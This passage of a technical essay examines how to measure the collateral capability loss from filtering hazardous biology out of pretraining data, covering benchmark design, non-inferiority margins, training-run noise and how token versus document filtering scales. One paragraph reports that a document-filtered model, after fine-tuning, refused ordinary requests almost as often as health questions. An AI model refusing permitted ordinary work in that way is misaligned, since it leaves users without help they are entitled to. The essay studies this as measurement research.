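Researchers disagree on how to count virology. Li and colleagues treated it as benign knowledge that the model should keep. Rathi and Radford included it in their medical target, along with medical genetics. O'Brien and colleagues left both subjects out of their measure of benign biology because the subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. MMLU-No-Bio also excludes them, so the two capability measures cover neither subject.

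Leaving subjects that overlap with the filtered material out of the benign biology score can hide a real loss. For example, a model might lose the ability to explain how a vaccine works or how a clinic tests for an inherited disease. But if the experimenter includes the whole subject, some of the drop in the score will come from losing knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

Suppose a virology test has 40 questions on target knowledge and 60 benign ones, and the filtered model answers 20 fewer correctly than its baseline. The overall score is the same whether those 20 were all target questions, which is what the filter's designers wanted, or all benign, which would be serious damage.

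Experts could instead label each question in the overlap. The capability test would then keep only the benign questions, and the target questions would count towards the safety measure. The labelling could follow the example of WMDP, where at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. WMDP's 4,157 questions cost over $200,000, or about $48 each, so 500 new benign questions might cost around $24,000 at the same rate. A developer already paying for several pretraining runs could afford this. O'Brien and colleagues spent up to $476,000 on theirs.

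Biosafety would be a good source of such questions. Li and colleagues mostly kept defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols out of WMDP, because removing it from a model could harm legitimate users. Questions about diagnosing infections or giving vaccines safely would also work.

Experts won't agree on every label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vector research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but they included the topic in WMDP-Bio because they believed that widespread public access to the information would bring little benefit and could do harm. Viral vectors account for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in their breakdown, and a gene therapist might well label many of them benign.

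A developer can deal with this by reporting the disputed questions separately. In the example above, suppose experts label 60 questions benign, 25 target and 15 disputed, and the 20 lost answers are to 6 benign, 8 target and 6 disputed questions. The capability cost is 10 percentage points (6 ÷ 60) without the disputed questions and 16 points (12 ÷ 75) with them. Publishing both figures lets readers decide for themselves where the boundary lies.

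The experts should finish labelling before anyone trains the filtered model. Otherwise they may be tempted to label whatever the model forgot as hazardous. They should also label a question by whether its answer is safe to give, even if the model can't learn that answer without learning something hazardous. No filter that removes the hazardous knowledge can avoid losing such answers, but the loss still affects legitimate users, so it belongs in the capability cost.

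With these precautions, expert labels are better than including or excluding a whole subject. But they still cover only the questions somebody thought to write, and a filter can damage capabilities its designers didn't expect it to affect.

### Estimating how much benign text a filter removes

The removed text is the best guide to where the collateral loss might be. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist has published precision figures of 58% and 44%, which would mean that roughly half of the removed documents were benign. The true share was probably much higher, because neither figure comes from a representative sample of the corpus.

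The 58% figure comes from a test set made up of labelled scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The dataset sizes that O'Brien and colleagues report imply that about 43% of this set was target text. Target text is surely much rarer on the web, and the rarer it is, the lower a filter's precision tends to be. The relationship is:

precision = recall × share of the corpus that is target text ÷ share of the corpus that the filter removes

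The blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. If 1% of all pretraining documents were target text and the filter caught 98% of them, its precision would be 0.98 × 1 ÷ 8.42, or about 12%. If 3% were target text, precision would be about 35%.

For the 44% figure, O'Brien and colleagues added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. They took these pages only from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so the 98% recall on this second set is no evidence about hazardous web pages that the blocklist did not flag.

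The same pages do give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on web pages. Llama labelled about 74,900 of them across the training, validation and test sets, and judged about 8,500, or 11%, to be target text. If these pages were typical of what the blocklist flagged, 89% of the web pages it removed were benign. That would be about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining corpus.

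This estimate agrees with the one from the two-stage filter, whose classifier cleared about eight of every nine documents that the blocklist had flagged. But the two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier's training data included Llama's labels. If Llama labeled too many pages harmless, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

Some of these errors come from how O'Brien and colleagues chose the terms. They kept a term if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, so a term could stay on the list even if most of its uses were in general biology. The list includes "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and "complement activation" (part of the immune response). The strict filter would discard a paper on blood-cell genetics that used both "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis".

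O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real corpus because labelling large amounts of data is difficult. A small random sample of the removed documents would be enough to estimate precision. If 11% of removed documents are target text, labelling 500 of them would give an estimate within about 3 percentage points, apart from labelling mistakes. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the labellers would have to find rare hazardous documents among the hundreds of millions the filter kept.

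### Writing questions from the removed documents

The same sample can supply questions for a capability test. A developer would draw removed documents at random from each source in the corpus, ask experts to pick out the benign ones, and write questions about what those documents teach.

O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen documents that their two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data. The documents include an article on lung-transplant rejection, a forum answer about errors in single-cell RNA sequencing, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a page on a cancelled basketball tournament, a discussion of protecting software from reverse engineering, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. The antibiotics entry's label would probably be disputed, because the researchers group documents on drugs and antimicrobial resistance with the likely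 target text, but many doctors would call the entry benign.

Some of these documents would be poor sources for questions. Removing one report on oil prices won't stop a model from learning about oil prices, because thousands of other pages cover them. The sequencing answer is more promising, since fewer documents explain the problem and many of them probably contain terms from the blocklist. Before writing a question about a fact, the developer should check how much of the corpus's text on it the filter removes.

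O'Brien and colleagues' method for writing hazardous-knowledge questions would also work for benign ones. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of 1,000 target papers and asked for multiple-choice questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts. If a filtered model gets a benign question wrong without the abstract but right with it, the model probably understood the question and lacked the knowledge.

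Model-written questions may be easy to guess, as some expert-written ones are. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer choices from WMDP-Bio, the models chose correctly 50–55% of the time. To make a stricter version of the test, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, about a third of the total, that all three models got right. A benign test needs the same check, because a filtered model can still guess correctly after losing the knowledge.

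The developer must also not choose questions based on the paired baseline's answers. Suppose the baseline reliably answers 100 of 400 questions correctly and answers the other 300 at random, getting 75 of them right. If the developer keeps only the 175 questions it got right, the baseline scores 100% on the final test. A second unfiltered model that reliably answers the same 100 would get about 19 of the remaining 75 right by chance, for a score of 68%. A filtered model would therefore appear to lose 32 points even if filtering had no effect. Using a separate unfiltered model to choose the questions solves this problem.

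A developer comparing several filters should sample test questions equally from the documents that each filter removed, then give every model the combined test. If all the questions come from documents that filter A removed, the test will catch most of A's mistakes but few of B's, and B could appear to dominate A for that reason alone.

A test built this way concentrates on the areas where filters do the most harm, so it will overstate the loss a typical user would notice. It complements a general biology test rather than replacing one.

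### Question formats and prediction loss

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and the results are easy to compare across experiments. But small models often do little better than chance on them, and larger ones can sometimes eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one.

A cloze test makes this harder because the model never sees the four choices together. The experimenter calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Some questions, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, don't work in this format, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 WMDP-Bio questions, which left 1,076.

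A filter can also remove exam-style text, leaving the filtered model less familiar with the format of the test. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both the filtered and the unfiltered model on multiple-choice documents. This raised accuracy on the stricter WMDP-Bio questions by about 2 points in both, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the gap between them. The same check would help interpret a loss on benign questions.

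Free-response questions come closest to how people use a chatbot. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answers were relevant, coherent and correct. For comparison, they used general, non-medical instructions from the Alpaca dataset. These instructions are distant from medicine, so they could show whether the models still followed instructions but not whether they had become worse at explaining biology. A set of free-response biology questions would fill this gap. Free-response questions only suit models that can hold a conversation, and the judge's mistakes add noise.

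Prediction loss on held-out text works even for very small models, because it changes gradually and has no chance level to rise above. Rathi and Radford used it on models with as few as 61 million parameters, with biology preprints as the adjacent text. They used a language model to remove medical documents, and then individual medical tokens, from the benign collections. Without this cleaning, some of the rise in "biology" loss would have come from losing the medical knowledge they wanted to remove.

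A small rise in average loss can hide a large gap in knowledge, as an MMLU average can. If 2% of the tokens in a biology paper depend on facts that the filter removed, and the loss on those tokens rises by 1 nat, the average rises by only 0.02 nats. Rathi and Radford also warn that prediction loss can favour loss masking over other filters, because masking acts directly on the loss for flagged tokens. Prediction loss may therefore exaggerate how much target knowledge a masked model has lost.

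Measuring loss only on the correct answers to exam questions reduces the dilution, because more of those tokens depend on the facts being tested. This can also work for small models, since the loss on a correct answer can rise even if the model was already too weak to choose it.

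## Telling a small capability loss from measurement noise

A filtered model and its paired baseline will rarely get the same score, even if the filter did no harm, because a test includes only some of the possible questions and every training run depends partly on chance. An experimenter who finds a small loss, or none, still has to work out how large a loss the results can rule out.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

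Suppose the baseline scores 50% on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, about 454 in total, and the filtered model scores 47%. The standard error of a score is its typical error from the choice of questions. For accuracy p on n questions it equals √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is about 2.3 points here. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 3.3 points.

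The measured loss is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 9.5. The interval includes zero, so the experimenter can truthfully report no significant drop. But it also includes a loss of 9 points, more than a third of the baseline's above-chance accuracy.

If the filter really lowered the score by 5 points, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level would miss the loss about two-thirds of the time. With fewer questions, the test would be even more likely to find "no significant drop". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that two methods are equivalent or that the test was too weak to tell them apart.

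Experimenters who run many tests often correct for multiple comparisons by demanding stronger evidence from each one, so that they don't mistake a chance result for a discovery. This is cautious when they want to claim an improvement, but it makes real losses easier to miss when they want to claim that a filter is harmless.

### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new treatment is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version for comparing two models on the same data when the new model has an advantage that its accuracy doesn't reflect. A filtered model's safety is such an advantage.

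The developer first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest capability loss that would be acceptable from the filter. After training and testing both models, the developer calculates a confidence interval for the loss and checks that its upper end is below the margin. At the one-sided 5% level, the upper end is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors. In the biology example this is 3 + 1.645 × 3.3, or about 8.4 points, so the filter would fail with a margin of 5. Failing would mean that the experiment couldn't rule out an unacceptable loss, not that the filter had caused one.

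A loss can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. If a larger test measures a loss of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.27, the loss is probably real. But the upper end of the interval is only about 1.0, so the filter would pass if the largest acceptable loss were 1.5 points.

In clinical trials, the choice of margin depends on statistical reasoning and clinical judgment, according to *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017). *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) instead used the smallest margin that its sample could test with at least 90% power, meaning at least a 90% chance of passing if there was no real difference. A developer who did this would accept larger losses when the test had fewer questions. The developer should instead base the margin on how large a loss users can tolerate,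 then make the test large enough to check it.

Developers and readers may disagree about the right margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) deals with this by reporting the tightest margin its data support. In the biology example, the developer would publish 8.5 points, and readers unwilling to accept a loss that large would know that the test had not ruled out a loss they consider too large.

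A developer who claims that a filter is non-inferior on several tests must show that it passes all of them. The developer does not need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. But a harmless filter with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

### How many questions a test needs

A filter that causes no capability loss has at least an 80% chance of passing at the one-sided 5% level only if the margin is at least 2.49 standard errors. The upper end of the interval is 1.645 standard errors above the measured loss, and the other 0.84 allows for an unlucky measurement. With 454 questions and a standard error of 3.3 points, the margin would have to be 8.3 points, about a third of the baseline's above-chance accuracy. If the filter actually lowered accuracy by 1 point, the margin would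 have to be 1 point wider.

A paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, gives a more precise result. The experimenter subtracts the filtered model's score from the baseline's on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error is √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly and n is the number of questions.

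Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy would differ in this way on half the questions, and pairing would not reduce the standard error. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score. At 50% accuracy, d is then about 25%. A filtered model and its baseline share a recipe and most of their training text, so d may be lower. The last column of the table assumes 10%.

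| Test | Unpaired | Paired, d = 25% | Paired, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology (454 questions): standard error | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| MMLU biology: smallest margin | 8.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| All of MMLU (14,042 questions): standard error | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| All of MMLU: smallest margin | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All figures are in percentage points and assume 50% accuracy, no true loss and 80% power. When d is 25%, pairing reduces noise as much as doubling the number of questions, and the experimenter only has to save each model's answers.

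The full MMLU test has a much tighter margin, but biology makes up only 3.2% of its questions, so even a severe loss there could fall within a 1-point margin. A developer who wants to rule out a small loss in biology needs more biology questions. A 2-point margin would take about 3,900 questions with d at 25%, or 1,500 with d at 10%. These would cost about $185,000 or $75,000, respectively, at WMDP's cost of $48 per question.

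Writing several questions about each removed document can save money, but they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that never read the document may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors from groups of related questions. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, this gave a standard error of 1.34, about three times the 0.44 given by the usual formula.

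### Variation between training runs

These standard errors estimate how much the result would vary with different questions, but they may not cover how much it would vary if the experimenter trained both models again. Each model's initial weights and the order of its training documents depend on a random seed. Filtering changes that order even when the seed is the same, because removing some documents moves others into different batches.

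*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the prediction loss of a 300-million-parameter model varied between runs, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two variances added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Changing either one alone seems to produce most of the variation, so giving the filtered model and its baseline the same initial weights may not help much if they are trained on the text in different orders.

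For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. The table compares the variation in the finished models' scores with the standard error from question sampling, which is calculated from the mean score and the number of questions. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

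| Test | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Question-sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered choices | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |

Runs differed by less than the question-sampling error on every test except MMLU with lettered choices, where the models were close to guessing. Noise this small could not explain swings as large as those in LAMBADA scores after fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error on a test with 1,000 questions.

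Madaan and colleagues suggest that the variation between runs is closer to what developers need when they compare two training datasets, and that its smaller size lets them detect finer differences. Wang objects that repeating the same questions can't show how the models would do on different ones. For a capability cost, Wang's objection is convincing, because the biology questions stand in for biology as a whole. The experimenter then needs to account for both sources of error:

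standard error = √(question-sampling error² + 2σ² ÷ r)

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, r is the number of runs of each model, and the question-sampling error comes from the paired analysis. The formula slightly overestimates the uncertainty because some of the variation between runs already shows up as disagreement on individual questions.

The paired analysis may capture all of that variation on some tests and miss part of it on others. Wang checked this by comparing models that differed only in their training seed. If the paired error included all of the variation, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Fewer did on HellaSwag, but more did on Natural Questions, a test of questions people typed into a search engine. A paired test can therefore show a significant capability loss between two models trained on identical data.

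On a large test, variation between runs can matter more than the number of questions. Suppose σ is 0.5 points on the full MMLU test and the paired question-sampling error is 0.42 points. With one run of each model, accounting for variation between runs raises the smallest margin from 1.0 to 2.0 points. Five runs of each would lower it to 1.3 points, whereas unlimited questions with one run of each would lower it only to 1.8.

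### Studies of noise in small pretraining runs

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds for each combination. Some of the corpora were filtered versions of others, though the filters selected for quality rather than safety. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points for some corpora on most of the ten tests. With a standard deviation of 2 points and one run of each model, even a test with unlimited questions would need a margin of about 7 points.

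The typical variation between runs was probably smaller than the largest estimate. An estimate from three runs is very rough, and the largest of many rough estimates tends to be too high. If the true standard deviation were 1 point for all 25 corpora, the largest of the 25 three-run estimates would typically be close to 2 points.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure this variation with less compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They then compared how much scores varied between runs with how much they fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of a run. Tests that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. An experimenter can therefore identify the noisy tests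 from a single run.

Despite that correlation, the two kinds of noise may differ in size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, argues that only the spread between independent runs can show how many seeds an experiment needs. Checkpoint noise is useful for choosing tests, but an error bar based on it could be too narrow.

Heineman and colleagues also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for 30 tests. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of 25 models trained on different corpora, and the noise is the fluctuation between final checkpoints. For models with 1 billion parameters, the ratio on MMLU was 9.8 for accuracy and 35.9 for the loss on the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On ARC-Challenge, the ratios were 6.6 and 44.8. Safety filters that remove a few percent of the text probably produce smaller differences than 25 distinct corpora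 do, so researchers running small filtering experiments have even more reason to measure loss as well as accuracy.

They also found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test. A developer measuring collateral loss shouldn't choose subjects by this ratio, because doing so could drop virology or medical genetics just for having noisy scores.

### One large run and several small ones

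With only one filtered model and one baseline, the experimenter can't tell the filter's effect from the seed's or estimate σ for the formula, even by adding more test questions.

Single runs are still common because pretraining is expensive. *SPICE* (2026) ran one seed per configuration, citing other recent studies that did the same, and used the compute it saved to tune the training settings.

If a developer can do one extra large run, a second baseline with a different seed would be a good choice. The developer could then measure the apparent capability loss of one unfiltered model relative to the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples of the same model, where there is no true effect to find. If two baselines differ by 2 points in biology, a 2-point loss after filtering is weak evidence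 that filtering caused it. But two runs can also have similar scores by chance, so a small difference between them doesn't prove that σ is small.

Training a smaller model several times can show whether a difference exceeds the noise at that size. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five 400-million-parameter models on each of two cleaned web corpora. The models' combined benchmark scores averaged 0.154 for the first corpus and 0.142 for the second, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and every model in the first group outscored every model in the second. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, all ten runs would take about 3% of the compute of one 6.9-billion-parameter run.

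The number of runs needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. If σ is 0.5 points and we ignore question-sampling error, a 1-point margin requires about four runs of each model, and a half-point margin requires about thirteen.

Matched seeds can reduce that number. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models, giving one model in each pair a first stage of training on synthetic data. The ordinary models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across the tests, and the extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, so the gains varied less than the scores. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, and three pairs weren't enough to tell whether it was positive or negative.

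In a filtering experiment, the developer could match the data order by leaving the remaining documents in their original positions and filling the gaps with replacement text. The filtered and unfiltered models would then be trained on most documents at the same point in the run.

Small runs are a less reliable guide to results in a large model. In *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al.), the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. Those comparisons used average scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the figure may not apply to the loss of biology capability from a biothreat filter. Filtering at two thresholds of one classifier is also likely to produce closer results than training on two arbitrary corpora, which would make their order harder to predict.

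### How uncertainty blurs the frontier

A filter's place on the frontier depends on comparisons with other filters, and each comparison has its own error. The next table compares the four invented filters again, with biology as the only capability test. In this example, each result has an independent standard error of 1.5 points on both axes. Errors in the baseline don't affect these comparisons, because they shift all four filters equally.

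| Invented filter | Measured safety gain | Measured biology cost | On the measured frontier? | Probability that no other filter dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | Yes | 61% |
| B | 14 | 1.5 | Yes | 90% |
| C | 12 | 2.5 | No | 41% |
| D | 20 | 5.0 | Yes | Over 99% |

To estimate these probabilities, an experimenter can draw a plausible true result for each filter from a normal distribution centred on its measurement, and repeat this thousands of times. A filter's probability of being on the frontier is the share of repetitions in which no other filter dominates it.

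Filter A is on the measured frontier only because it has the smallest capability loss, 1 point less than B's. That difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, so there is about a 32% chance that B's loss is really smaller, in which case B would almost certainly dominate A. Filter C is off the measured frontier but has a 41% chance of belonging on it. D is nearly certain to belong on the frontier because its safety gain is 6 points higher than any other filter's.

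Published rankings of models have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A graph of filters could show each filter's probability beside its point, so that readers don't take a line through A, B and D as settled.

These probabilities don't correct for choosing the best of many results. Suppose ten filters have the same safety gain and each has a true loss of 2 points in biology, measured with a standard error of 1.5. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the smallest measured loss will average 2 − 1.54 × 1.5, or −0.3 points, which looks like a slight improvement. Simulating around the measured values would give the filter with this result a high probability of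 being on the frontier, because the simulation starts from the lucky measurement.

Retraining the chosen model with a new seed would correct for a lucky training run, but the developer should also test the model on questions that weren't used to choose it. If another run is too expensive, the developer can fit a smooth curve to the results from all the thresholds in a sweep and report the curve's value at the chosen threshold. Neighbouring thresholds remove similar text, so a result far better than those on either side is probably due to luck.

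## How finer filtering and larger models change the trade-off

Token filters keep the harmless text around a hazardous passage, so they might remove as much target knowledge as document filters with less loss of other capabilities. Rathi and Radford tested this and measured how the trade-off changes as models grow. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as the target and biology as the adjacent domain.

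The experiments used models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At each size, they compared an unfiltered baseline with document removal, token loss masking and token removal. Larger models trained on more text, in proportion to their size.

### Why token filtering loses less biology

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed examples of medical tokens. They ran documents through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled its neighbours as medical if they activated at least one, so that the labels would cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small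 classifier on these labels and used it to score the whole corpus.

Medical tokens were widely scattered. Only about 23% of documents had none, while in 37% they made up more than a tenth of the text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, removing them would discard non-medical text equal to 9% of the corpus. At least 19% of all documents (37% − 18%) would remain even though more than a tenth of their tokens are medical.

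This scattering probably explains why token filtering dominated document filtering in Rathi and Radford's threshold sweep on 521-million-parameter models. The comparison may slightly favour token filtering, because they used the same labelling method to remove medical tokens from the biology test text. They therefore scored the models on the kind of token that the token filter is meant to keep.

Biology may also be too easy a test of collateral loss. Rathi and Radford exclude public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare from their definition of medicine, so these subjects count as benign. They are probably closer to the removed text than most biology is, but Rathi and Radford did not score them separately.

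Rathi and Radford also compared several token classifiers, each set to flag 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate ones made better filters. Chen and colleagues had found that a higher F1 score didn't guarantee a better filter, perhaps because they scored their classifiers on synthetic exam answers. Rathi and Radford drew their test set from the same collection of web pages they were filtering.

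### Exam questions, free responses and refusals

Rathi and Radford briefly fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them in that format. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Consistent with the sweep, token filtering lowered scores on MMLU's medical subjects more than document filtering did, while scores on benign subjects were about the same.

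The slight loss in biology appears only in the description beside the graph, while the main text reports no noticeable degradation on benign subjects. If the biology score comes from MMLU's 454 high-school and college biology questions, even a paired comparison would have a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.3 points, so the "slight" loss could be noise or a real drop of several points.

The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the baseline. Their responses to general instructions were only very slightly worse, in a test with a single random seed.

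Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the baseline did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would miss this loss of usefulness.

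### Converting a loss into training compute

Prediction loss is hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Rathi and Radford therefore converted losses into a compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss

Their appendix has this ratio upside down, but the figures they quote follow the form above.

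The experimenter takes unfiltered models of several sizes, plots their loss on one domain against their training compute, using logarithmic scales on both axes, and joins the points with straight lines. The experimenter then finds the filtered model's loss on that curve and reads off the corresponding compute.

Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 3.2 with 10 units of compute and 2.8 with 100 units, while a filtered model trained with 1,000 units reaches 3.0. On the logarithmic plot, the baseline curve passes through 3.0 at about 30 units. The slowdown is the ratio of the compute the filtered model used to the compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well, which is 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33.

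For models with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown on medical text of over 7,000 times with token removal and around 30 times with document filtering. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in these experiments, so each slowdown corresponds to the size of an equally capable unfiltered model. The document-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal was about as good as one with 22 million.

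The largest baseline in the main experiments used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal seems to require extending the curve beyond the data. The slowdown would be about 5,000-fold if the true curve were 20% steeper in that region, and about 12,000-fold if it were 20% shallower. In either case, token removal would be far more effective than document filtering, whose slowdown falls within the measured range.

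### The missing figure for biology

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures a safety gain. Expressing the capability cost in compute as well requires the slowdown on biology, which Rathi and Radford don't report. They could calculate it from their existing results, because they plotted biology loss against compute for every set of models.

The biology figure could be larger than the raw losses suggest. On the invented curve above, loss falls so slowly with compute that a 1% rise in loss corresponds to a slowdown of 1.19, a 5% rise to 2.3, and a 10% rise to 5.2. A 5% rise in biology loss would therefore mean that, for biology, more than half of the model's training compute had been wasted.

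The conversion magnifies noise in the same way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured how much loss varies between runs. For two models with losses near 3.0 on the invented curve, a difference of one standard error from that variation would look like a slowdown of about 1.07. An adjacent slowdown of 1.05 from single runs is therefore weak evidence of any capability loss, but the target slowdowns are much too large for this kind of noise to explain.

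### How the trade-off changes with model size

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on medicine as the models grew, because medical loss fell faster with compute in the unfiltered models than in the filtered ones. If unfiltered loss is proportional to C^(−α) and filtered loss to C^(−β), where C is training compute and β is smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, 100 times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by 10.

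Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but kept papers on virology. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed subjects but stayed close to the baseline on virology and general text. They trained only one model per condition at the two largest sizes.

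Small models may improve on a specialised subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger models may learn more of the subject itself, which the remaining text doesn't teach. If so, an experiment on small models will understate the safety gain from filtering a larger model's data.

The same reasoning suggests that experiments on small models could miss collateral loss. A 61-million-parameter model may learn little about immunology whether or not the filter removes half the articles on it, while a larger model would have learned their contents. Roland and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they left all the virology papers in the training data and sorted text by its source, so no classifier removed benign text by mistake. Their test of general text also doesn't separately score subjects close to the removed ones.

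Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, even though the slowdown grew. They improved less with size than the unfiltered models did. A developer worried about a particular dangerous capability therefore needs the model's absolute score on it as well as the slowdown.

### Aggressive filters at larger sizes

Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold for models of several sizes, up to 521 million parameters, using loss masking. At a given size, the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything. But as the models grew, aggressive filtering came closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss. Their explanation is that a very low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and most of the related benign text, and that a large enough model can learn the benign subjects from what remains.

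This result compares models trained with different amounts of compute. Suppose a mild filter gives a 200-million-parameter model a non-medical loss of 3.2 and a medical loss of 3.6, while an aggressive filter gives a 500-million-parameter model losses of 3.2 and 4.0. The aggressive filter dominates on those two axes, but its model took about six times as much compute to train, so neither filter dominates when compute is added as a third axis.

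Under a fixed recipe, a developer can't make up for an aggressive filter by training a larger model. Some of the general loss may come from masking, since a run that masks half of its tokens learns from only the other half.

A filter's accuracy still matters when a developer can't make it more aggressive. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered also reduced the effect of filtering by about a factor of ten.

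### Why the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that the effect of filtering could be "U-shaped", growing with model size and then shrinking. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The number of missed examples also grows with the corpus. A filter with 98% recall misses 2,000 of 100,000 hazardous documents, and 20,000 if the corpus is ten times as large. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a larger model may need a more accurate filter. The trend measured so far is the opposite, but the largest models in these experiments were much smaller than the ones developers worry about most.

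A benchmark run at one small size can't show how the trade-off changes as models grow, and it might rank a mild filter above an aggressive one that would be better in a larger model. Training models with 61, 113 and 224 million parameters together takes only about a quarter of the compute needed to train one with 521 million. A developer could train all four sizes for each filter and for the baseline, then report the slowdown at each size for the target and adjacent domains. With these sizes, a medical slowdown above about 70 would fall outside the baseline curve, so the developer should mark any higher figure as an extrapolation.

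### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

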